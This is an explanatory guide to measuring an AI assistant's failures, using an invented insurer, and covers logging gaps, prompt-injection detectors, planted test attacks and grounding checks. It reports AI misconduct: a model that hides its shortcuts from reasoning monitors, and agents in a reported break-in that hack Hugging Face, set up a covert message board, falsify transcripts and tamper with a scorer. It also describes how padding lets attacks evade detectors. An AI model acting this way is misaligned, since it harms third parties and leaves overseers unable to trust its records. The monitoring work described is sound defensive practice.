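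The mix of users matters just as much. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of conversations about cars and 5% of conversations about homes. When nine in ten customers ask about cars and the rest ask about homes, the overall failure rate is 1.4%. If four in ten ask about homes after a storm, the rate rises to 2.6%, although the assistant is as good at both subjects as before. A change in the mix can also hide a decline in performance. If both failure rates rose by a fifth while the share of home questions dropped from 10% to 2%, the overall rate would fall from 1.4% to 1.3%. Reporting the two subjects separately solves this problem, as does calculating the overall rate with the same mix every month.

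Some harm happens after the conversation ends, as when the wrong answer about flood cover comes to light only in a flood. Recent months therefore look better than older ones, because fewer of their complaints have arrived. Say the insurer had traced 8 complaints to June's conversations by the end of July and 20 by December, when it had traced 7 to November's. It should compare November's 7 with June's 8, not the 20, so that both months are counted after about the same delay. If it kept logs for only 30 days, it couldn't look up what the assistant had told a customer who complained months later.

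The number of confirmed violations also tends to rise when reviewers read more conversations. In April, the insurer's reviewers read 500 flagged conversations and confirmed 41 violations. In May, with two new colleagues, they read 1,000 and confirmed 70. The confirmed share fell from 8.2% to 7.0%, so the higher count doesn't show that the assistant was getting worse. The lower share doesn't prove that it improved either, because the reviewers may have started with the most suspicious flags. Each count needs to be reported with the number of conversations reviewed and how the reviewers chose them.

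### Why logs have gaps

A March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, describes many of the causes. It draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and with specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

Participants complained that monitoring methods and tools lack trusted standards. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". An insurer that asks three suppliers for their logs can therefore expect each supplier to define a log differently. Participants also had trouble with logging across distributed infrastructure, where the parts of a system run on separate machines. With multiple AI agents, communication delays can make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

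Privacy is a harder problem because more complete logs are more intrusive. Removing names may not be enough, since timestamps and details of people's activity can still identify them. Companies may also need consent to share logs that contain personal data, or may have promised business customers not to share them. As a compromise, the insurer could delete most conversations after 30 days but keep a random 1% for longer, with restricted access. That would be 2,000 conversations a month, enough to estimate a 2% failure rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

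One participant called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". A dashboard that shows only 2% leaves this uncertainty out. A more complete entry for the insurer would be 2% of logged conversations, with 15% unlogged.

A company's logs miss some AI use because employees also use AI services through personal accounts. If a claims handler pastes a customer's letter into her own chatbot, the failure rate of the insurer's assistant doesn't change, but any claim about the insurer's overall use of AI has to account for it. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. Typed messages are easier to scan than attachments, so an insurer could end up with good data on injections in typed messages but little on those in attachments, which are more dangerous.

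Rao and colleagues set out to collect problems rather than measure how common each one is. Their report is good evidence that logs have these gaps, but it can't be used to estimate how large the gaps are at any particular company.

### When behaviour disappears from the record

A metric can improve because the behaviour it counts has become hidden. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. In 100 tasks before this training, the model takes 30 shortcuts and mentions 20. In 100 tasks afterwards, it takes 32 and mentions 5. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by three-quarters, while unmentioned ones have risen from 10 to 27.

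A model penalized for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by not taking them, or by taking them and not writing about them. Someone who monitored only the reasoning text would report a great success in either case.

To count the shortcuts the model doesn't mention, the developer needs evidence other than the model's own account of its work. An insurer can use the same kind of check. Suppose the supplier retrains the assistant to avoid answers the policy-violation detector flags, and the flags drop by half. If refunds above the £20 limit have also halved in the ledger, the improvement is probably real, at least for refunds. If they haven't, the assistant may only have stopped producing the sentences the detector flags.

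The problem may grow with newer models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A fall in flags after a change of model may therefore be partly due to lower monitorability.

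### What the records of the Hugging Face break-in could establish

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not aware of the break-in at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although records of it existed.

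The logs were much more useful afterwards. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and on a copy of the cache that the agents had turned into a message board. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

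The investigators also tested whether their records were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had pieces missing, so the records covered only a bit over 90% of that activity. The insurer could run the same test by drawing 100 refunds at random from its ledger and searching its logs for the conversation behind each. Even if it found all 100, as many as 3% of refunds could still lack a logged conversation, at the 95% confidence level.

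The way records are selected limits what we can learn from them. OpenAI found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so researchers can use them to study how the attackers behaved but not to estimate what share of agents attacked. A later set came from a search for agents that had used the message board. The 700 out of 1,200 is therefore a share of the board's users, and it leaves out most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in those experiments.

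In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of tool calls, so the transcript didn't match what had really happened. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash check would not have caught the falsified entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them. METR also couldn't rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages on the board, though it thought this unlikely. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator permissions on the systems that ran the board.

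The transcripts had no times for individual actions either. METR reconstructed these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The greatest weakness may have been the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that METR identified in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The results also depended on the definition used. By a strict standard, at least 20% of the agents under investigation showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates came to around 50% using looser criteria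 that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. The investigation excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards since May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and whether the company's safeguards had worked. It is therefore strong evidence about what happened in one week, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents do such things.

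### US guidance on monitors and evidence

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives voluntary guidance for incidents of this kind. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies note that it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Two of its ten practices concern records directly. Practice 4 is to validate and secure monitors, and practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence.

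An insurer could validate its monitor by sending 50 test conversations with known violations through the assistant and checking how many are logged and how many are flagged on the dashboard. Suppose 40 are logged and 32 of those are flagged. This means ten are missing from the log and the detector missed eight of the 40 it could check. Testing the detector on stored conversations would have revealed only the eight misses. The test conversations need a label so that nobody counts them as real violations.

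Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is so much data to review. The caution is sensible, but people can't read everything, so in practice it means having them check a sample of what the AI monitor passed as well as what it flagged.

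The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies treat an action that results from a prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker directed it. If hidden text in an invoice causes the insurer's assistant to pay a refund, the payment is a policy violation on the insurer's dashboard but not a control incident under the guidance. An insurer that reports both counts should keep them separate.

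After a serious failure, the insurer should act quickly to preserve evidence by stopping automatic deletion and copying the conversation, the tool calls, the retrieved documents, and the versions of the model and detector to storage that the assistant can't write to. METR couldn't fully vouch for OpenAI's copy of the message board because it was made a week after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. More detailed instructions may follow, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

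## Counting prompt injection attempts

A dashboard line that reads "prompt injections: 2,178" could refer to the number of attempts that attackers made, that a detector flagged, that the system blocked, or that changed what the system did. Dashboards often merge these four counts into one figure, although each supports a different claim.

Suppose the insurer faced 200 attempts last month and its detector flagged 180 of them. The system blocks only messages with very high detector scores, to avoid turning away genuine customers, and it stopped 150 of the attempts. The other 50 reached the assistant, which followed the attacker's instructions in 3 cases.

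| Quantity | Insurer's month | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made | 200 | How exposed the assistant is to attackers |
| Attempts flagged | 180 | How much of the attack traffic the detector notices |
| Attempts blocked | 150 | How much of it the filter keeps away from the assistant |
| Attempts that changed what the system did | 3 | How often the system fails |

Only the last row measures failure. The first row, the number of attempts, depends on the attackers. The insurer can't observe that number directly and has to estimate it from flags, many of which are false.

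### Attempts and effects in real data

The number of attempts can be far larger than the number of effects. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for phrases typical of injections, and confirmed 15,387 injections. They then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models reading pages as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models could see the page's structure. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the security organisation OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications despite limited incidents, which is consistent with this gap between attempts and effects.

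*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that shows all four quantities. Participants wrote emails meant to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorised message. The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions. The defences detected about 183,000 and missed about 180,000, and the rest never reached the assistant. The organisers recorded what the assistant did even when a defence had detected the attack. The assistant called the email tool in 34,000 of the detected cases and 7,200 of the undetected ones. It sent the intended content to the attacker's intended address in only about 3,000 undetected cases, under 1% of all submissions.

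The last two figures differ because they are based on different definitions of success. An attacker who wanted a specific message sent would count 3,000 successes. The assistant's owner should count 7,200, because an email sent to the wrong address is still unauthorised.

A model can also follow an injection that it is able to recognise. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, 15 models took a detection test and separately carried out tasks on the pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test.

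Deciding whether an attempt changed anything can take some work. If the insurer's assistant approved a refund after reading a doctored invoice, it might have approved the refund anyway. To check, the insurer can replay the conversation in a test environment with and without the hidden instruction, several times each because the assistant's answers vary. If the assistant approves the refund in nine of ten replays with the instruction and one of ten without it, the instruction probably made the difference.

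The insurer also needs to choose a unit of counting. The 12,075 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main source were on 9,676 pages but only 285 hosts, because some site owners had put the same text on many pages. If one fraudster's invoice template reaches the insurer through 150 customers, that is 150 attempts but perhaps only one attacker. Reporting the number of distinct texts alongside the number of attempts reveals such a campaign.

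### How detectors work

Most injection detectors are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. They give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes two places to put a detector. An application's developer can check each request before sending it to the model, or the model's supplier can check the requests of all its customers. The supplier has the harder job because its traffic includes a vast number of ordinary chats, nearly all harmless. In a system that uses tools, the detector also needs to check what the tools return, which for the insurer includes the text of attachments.

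Two other designs are common. Some detectors check whether the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) shift suspiciously after it reads an outside document. Others use a general-purpose model to check whether a text contains an injection, which usually costs more per message.

With any of these designs, raising the threshold makes the detector give fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, then report the share of attacks it catches at that threshold.

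### Error rates in recent tests

The most useful independent comparison for a system like the insurer's is by Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu tested 15 detectors on text that software tools return to an AI agent, using two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and email, while τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. The results for five of the detectors were:

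| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2% | 53% | 95% |

The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the other columns use a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on that benchmark. Across all 15 detectors, false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to over 90%.

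PIGuard had the best result on BIPIA and almost the worst on AgentDojo. It also gave the highest possible injection score to a harmless message confirming a password change. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, though not on the attacks in Liu's test. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. If so, the insurer can't rely on a supplier's benchmark score unless the benchmark's inputs resemble the insurer's own messages and attachments.

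False alarms add up over a task. ProtectAI v2, another of the 15, flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo. Most tasks involve several outputs, so it would have interrupted 69% of harmless tasks.

The choice of harmless text matters just as much. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security or instructions. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard detector based on internal activations scored almost perfectly in the usual evaluation but flagged a median 98% of harmless text that looked like an injection. The insurer's customers often write such text, for example "ignore my last message, I meant the other car".

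Small tests can't establish a low false-positive rate. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several detectors raised no false alarms on 150 harmless queries, but the 95% confidence interval for each one's false-positive rate extends to 2.4%. By the same method, the insurer would need about 3,700 harmless messages with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

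Most of these tests use static attacks, which nobody has adjusted to get past the detector, so Liu treats the detection figures as upper bounds. The email competition gives some idea of what happens when attackers adapt. The organisers strengthened the defences between its two phases, and participants knew in general which defences they faced. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the original detectors on the attacks that had triggered the email tool. Microsoft's text classifier caught 60% of those from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second. The detection rate of a general-purpose model fell only from 99% to 97%, and that of a detector based on activations rose from 76% to 90%. Microsoft researchers helped run the competition, so this isn't a fully independent test of Microsoft's classifier, but the results show no sign of bias in its favour.

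An attacker may be able to evade detection without changing the injected instructions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls. One detector caught 77% of attacked sessions, but only 3% after the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the injected text. They didn't test whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agent.

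### Why most flags are false

Suppose 200 of the insurer's 200,000 conversations contain a real attempt, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 180 of the 200 attempts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 199,800 harmless conversations, which is 1,998. The dashboard therefore shows 2,178 flags, of which 180, or about 8%, are real attempts.

In general, with $N$ conversations, $T$ real attempts, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, the expected number of flags is

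$$F = sT + f(N - T),$$

and the share of them that are real, called the precision, is $sT/F$. When attacks are rare, the second term dominates. If the false-positive rate doubles to 2%, perhaps after an update to the detector, flags rise to 4,176 with no change in attacks. If attacks double instead, flags rise only to 2,356. The raw count is therefore much more sensitive to the detector's mistakes than to the attackers' activity.

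This problem is hard to see on benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The insurer's detector would have a precision of 99% on a benchmark that was half attacks. In one of the researchers' own tests, a detector that ranked sessions fairly well raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained an attack. At the insurer's rate of one in 1,000, that detector's precision would be 0.4%.

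Precision also depends on what harmless customers write. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them resembled attacks. Suppose the insurer starts selling cybercrime cover, and 2,000 conversations a month turn to phishing and hacked accounts. If the detector wrongly flags 31% of these instead of 1%, the dashboard will show 600 more flags a month.

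The insurer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% at the same sensitivity for half of its flags to be real, and that rate is hard to achieve. The detector that Jacob and colleagues built caught 65% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while an earlier one, PromptGuard, caught 9%. The comparison used the researchers' own benchmark, which probably favours their detector. If the insurer's detector matched the newer one's rates, it would produce about 330 flags, 40% of them real, but it would miss 70 attacks instead of 20.

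The easier remedy is to have people check the flags. At two minutes each, checking 2,178 flags takes about 73 hours. The insurer can then report 180 confirmed attempts. It also gets a good estimate of the detector's false-positive rate on its own conversations, because it knows the number of false flags and almost all the conversations are harmless. It still doesn't know how many attempts the detector missed.

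### Planting harmless test attacks

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is a poor way to find missed attacks when attacks are this rare. With 20 missed attempts among 197,822 unflagged conversations, a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 to expect to find one. Sending in a known number of attacks and counting how many the detector flags is much easier.

The insurer's team writes 80 test attacks and sends them through the same website and app as customers, spread over the month. The team labels them, as it does the 50 test conversations for validating the monitor, but keeps the labels where the detector can't read them. These tests can also expose faults outside the detector. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* describes a case where the software treated a detector's cut-off answers as "harmless", and the overall detection rate fell to 55%.

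The attacks have to be harmless, so it's better to send the demand for a refund from a test account that can't receive money than to replace it with something trivial, such as a request for a poem. A trivial request could distort the result. In Liu's tests on BIPIA, almost every detector missed most injections that asked for a harmless, unrelated task. Keeping the demand for a refund also lets the insurer see whether the assistant would have obeyed it.

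If the detector catches 72 of the 80, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 95%. The 180 confirmed attempts then suggest that there were

$$\hat T = \frac{180}{0.90} = 200$$

real ones. The ends of the interval give about 190 and 221. This range reflects only the uncertainty about sensitivity, and it assumes that the reviewers judged every flag correctly. Correcting for their mistakes takes a further step.

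The estimate also depends on the mix of planted attacks. Suppose the detector caught all 60 planted attacks that were typed messages but only 12 of the 20 in attachments. Suppose too that 120 of the 180 confirmed real attempts were typed and 60 came in attachments. Dividing each group by its own sensitivity gives 120 typed attempts and 100 in attachments, for a total of 220 instead of 200. The attachment figure is rough. Catching 12 out of 20 is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the true number of attachment attempts could be between about 77 and 155. Planting more attacks in attachments would narrow this range.

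However large the sample, the result applies only to attacks like those planted. If attackers also made 50 attempts in a style that the insurer's team had never seen and the detector always missed, the detector would still catch 72 of the 80 planted attacks and reviewers would still confirm 180 real ones. The estimate would still be 200, but the true number would be 250. Such a gap is plausible, since *WAInjectBench (2025)*, a benchmark of detectors for web agents, found that they generally caught attacks containing explicit instructions but that performance varied substantially across attack types. The insurer can safely report "at least 180 attempts" and "about 200 attempts of the kinds we planted".

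### Interpreting a falling count

Suppose the insurer's reviewers check every flag in both September and October, and confirmed attempts fall from 180 to 120. There may have been fewer attacks, the detector may have gotten worse, or attackers may have learned to hide their instructions better. A smaller fall, say from 180 to 165, could easily be chance.

The check that helps to separate these explanations is to repeat the planted test each month with two sets of attacks. One is the original 80, unchanged. The other is a new set that the team bases on techniques from recent attacks elsewhere. October's results might look like one of these:

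| Original set caught | New set caught | What it suggests | Estimated real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 | Fewer attacks | About 133 |
| 48 of 80 | 48 of 80 | A worse detector | About 200 |
| 72 of 80 | 40 of 80 | Better-hidden attacks are possible | About 133 to 240 |

In the third case, the detector catches old attacks as well as before but misses half of the new kind. The planted test can't show whether real attackers have switched. There were about 133 attempts if none of them have and about 240 if all of them have. To find out, the insurer could improve how well the detector catches the new techniques and run it on the stored conversations from both months.

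The people who train the detector shouldn't see the original set, or they may train the detector to recognise it. The new set needs to be replaced regularly because attackers' methods keep changing. Gavish (2026) similarly says of defence, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect injection isn't a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

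A rising count also needs careful interpretation. Google scanned an archive of public web pages for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, many of them in articles about prompt injection. Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Because Google used the same scan each time, a change in the detector is unlikely to explain the increase. But the scan could miss uncommon wording, and the archive leaves out most social media, so the 32% applies only to recognisable injections on the archived pages.

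If attackers use a technique that nobody has thought to plant, the insurer may still see its effects. A refund that no reviewer can justify from the customer's claim is worth investigating even if the detector didn't flag it. The insurer could check a random 200 of the assistant's 1,900 monthly refunds this way, along with all the unusually large ones. This could uncover successful attempts that the detector missed, but it wouldn't reveal how many attempts failed.

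## Estimating grounding failures and policy violations

Grounding failures and policy violations are faults in what the invented insurer's assistant says and does, whereas the number of injections that reach it depends largely on attackers. A reviewer can usually recognise these faults by checking the conversation against the documents and the rules. Grounding failures are also common enough to appear in a modest random sample, unlike missed injections. The definitions still need care, because reviewers who understand "unsupported" differently will get different failure rates from the same answers.

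### Supported by the source or true in the world

Suppose the insurer's document on home cover gives the excess for floods (the part of a loss that the customer pays) as £250. On 1 July the insurer raises the excess to £500 but does not replace the document. In August a customer asks about the excess, and the assistant looks up the document and wrongly answers £250. The answer matches its source, so it passes the grounding detector, and it would also pass a careful reviewer who had only the document to check it against.

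Support and truth can come apart in both directions:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the retrieved document | "Your excess is £500", from an updated document | "Your excess is £250", from the old document |
| Not supported by it | "The claims line is open on Sundays", which is correct but appears in no document | "You pay no excess for floods", which the assistant made up |

A grounding check counts the bottom row as failures, while a check of factual correctness counts the right-hand column. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two definitions as formulas:

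$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c : R \not\models c\big]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c : R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and untrue})\big]$$

Here $c$ is a claim in the answer, $R$ is the reference text, $R \models c$ means that the text provides enough evidence for the claim, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The Sunday answer is a failure only by the first formula, and the £250 answer only by the second. Outdated documents can cause correct answers to be counted as failures. If the assistant happened to give the correct figure of £500, the answer would contradict the outdated document and be a failure by both formulas.

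It is reasonable to measure whether an assistant's answers are supported by its documents if it is meant to keep to them. But the insurer should label the result "unsupported answers", since the number of wrong answers would be different. It also needs a separate check for stale documents, such as having a claims handler compare a small random sample of answers with the insurance policies in force on the day.

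### One claim or the whole answer

An answer about flood cover might contain five claims. If 1% of claims are unsupported and the failures occur independently, then $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%, of such answers contain at least one unsupported claim. The insurer could truthfully report a failure rate of 1% of claims or 4.9% of answers for the same month. Its estimand counts an answer as a failure if any claim lacks support, so the rate would rise if a new model wrote longer answers with more claims, even if each claim were just as reliable.

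Reviewers don't always apply that rule, even when a benchmark assumes they do. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. Five language models judged each sentence separately. For all five models, the human labels on two of the collections correlated better with the average of the sentence verdicts than with the strict rule. On the other two collections, this was true for three of the five models. People seem to have accepted some summaries because most of the sentences were right.

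The models could have been too strict, so an annotator checked sentences that all five had rejected in summaries labeled "faithful". Between 50% and 89% of those sentences, depending on the collection, were unsupported. The insurer can avoid this problem by having reviewers mark each claim and using a spreadsheet to calculate from those marks whether the answer fails.

### Written rules and classifier categories

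Some policy violations are easy to define. The insurer's assistant must not refund more than £20 without human approval, and reviewers will rarely disagree about whether it broke that rule. Violations of a rule against giving legal advice are harder to define. One reviewer will think that "you could complain to the ombudsman" breaks the rule, and another will think it's ordinary customer service.

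*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces some disagreements between annotators to gaps in the policy. Some annotators marked a response as unsafe because the model deflected a harmful message without objecting to it, and others did so because the model asked follow-up questions on a harmful topic. The reference labels called both kinds of response safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either. Someone had to decide what the policy meant and write it down. Better training would not have fixed the disagreements, because the annotators weren't being careless.

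Policy classifiers sort text into categories of harm that their developers chose, such as violence or hate. The insurer's refund limit is not one of these categories. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, with false alarms on 9% of harmless cases. On prompt injections in a benchmark of tool-using agents, it flagged 54%, with false alarms on 10%. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore applies only to the supplier's categories, and the insurer has to test the classifier against the insurer's rules.

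### How far reviewers agree

Raw agreement between two reviewers looks high whenever failures are rare, because both will pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. Say two reviewers read the same 1,000 answers, each marks 40 as unsupported, and they agree on 96% of the answers. Chance alone would give about 92%, so kappa is only 0.48. Of the 60 answers that at least one of them marked, they agreed on 20.

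Clear instructions and narrow questions seem to help reviewers agree. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience used a shared guideline to decide whether a written policy permitted a requested action. They were unanimous in 186 of 200 cases, with a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two people) of 0.91. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on whether answers were factually correct. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose the same one of four options (allow, warn, review or refuse) for 85.5% of 27,819 items. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but an insurer whose reviewers reach a kappa of only 0.5 on a yes-or-no question should probably rewrite its definition before collecting more labels.

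*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on whether passages gave full, partial or no support to sentences in an answer. They agreed 56% of the time, and most disagreements involved partial support. Another person who reviewed the disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Human labels are the best standard available, but they also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous examples and labelling mistakes in the benchmarks that researchers use to test grounding checkers.

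### How automatic checkers compare with people

A grounding checker is either a small model trained for the task or a general-purpose model instructed to compare an answer with its source. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on four sets of summaries with human labels. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of sound summaries passed. Random guessing scores 50%. The best checker averaged 77%. On FaithBench, whose makers chose summaries that checkers disagreed about, the best score was 69%.

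Tamber and colleagues raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84% by showing the judge other summaries of the same article, with errors annotated by people. The judge caught 322 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly rejected 27 of 203 good ones. If 4% of an assistant's answers were unsupported, a checker with those error rates would flag 16% of all answers, and four-fifths of its flags would be wrong. Ordinary answers are easier to check than FaithBench summaries, and current models are better than those tested, so the insurer might see fewer false alarms. It could also use the same method by giving its checker labelled examples about its own documents.

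Even a strong model can apply the wrong definition. Valjakka and colleagues had seven models judge 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and compared the judgments with human labels for factual correctness. When the instructions asked whether a short reference answer supported each answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 144 of the 300 answers from one generating model and missed no failures. When the instructions asked about correctness instead, it wrongly rejected 40 and missed 17. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong rejections only fell from 28 to 24. The two models evidently interpreted the original, ambiguous instructions differently. For the insurer, most of GPT-5.4's 144 rejections might be right, because a true but unsupported answer counts as a grounding failure. The insurer would have to test its checker against labels that use its own definition.

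Evidence on policy labels is more limited. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a model and a person scored 82 written justifications for policy verdicts and agreed on 92% for one criterion and 85% for another. With so few cases, the second figure could be anywhere from about 76% to 91%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model used at the image-sharing company Pinterest was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy on expert-labelled content. Pinterest ran this evaluation itself, on policies for which it had refined the instructions.

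A checker with a good average score can still give the wrong total. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic metrics misestimate the factual accuracy of whole systems, and do so inconsistently, so ranking two assistants by their raw scores is risky. Relying on flags also hides the failures the checker missed. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the repair step covered only flagged answers, so it missed 203 answers that people had marked as containing hallucinations.

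### A sampled review, step by step

The insurer's grounding detector flagged 12,000 of 200,000 answers last month (one per conversation, for simplicity), so the dashboard shows 6%. To estimate the true rate, people have to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, much as NIST suggests labelling a sample of live traffic.

1. *Fix the population.* It is the 200,000 logged answers, so the result won't cover unlogged conversations.
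2. *Split it by flag.* This gives 12,000 flagged answers and 188,000 unflagged ones.
3. *Draw at random from each group.* The insurer takes 400 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would spoil the sample.
4. *Mix the samples and hide the flags.* A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict tends to drift towards it. In the TREC study, agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72% when the judges edited its labels instead of starting from scratch.
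5. *Have two people label each answer.* They work claim by claim with the retrieved passages in front of them, and a third person settles disagreements.
6. *Scale up each group separately, then add.*

The reviewers find 208 of the 400 flagged answers unsupported (52%), and 8 of the 1,000 unflagged ones (0.8%). The estimated total is

$$12{,}000 \times 0.52 + 188{,}000 \times 0.008 = 6{,}240 + 1{,}504 = 7{,}744,$$

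or 3.9% of all answers. The dashboard's 6% includes 5,760 sound answers and leaves out 1,504 unsupported ones.

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. With $N_h$ answers in group $h$, $n_h$ reviews and an observed failure share $p_h$, the standard error of the total is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h N_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}} = \sqrt{89{,}856 + 280{,}490} \approx 609 .$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1,190 answers, which makes the 95% interval roughly 3.3% to 4.5%. A method better suited to counts as small as 8 gives an interval of 3.4% to 4.7%.

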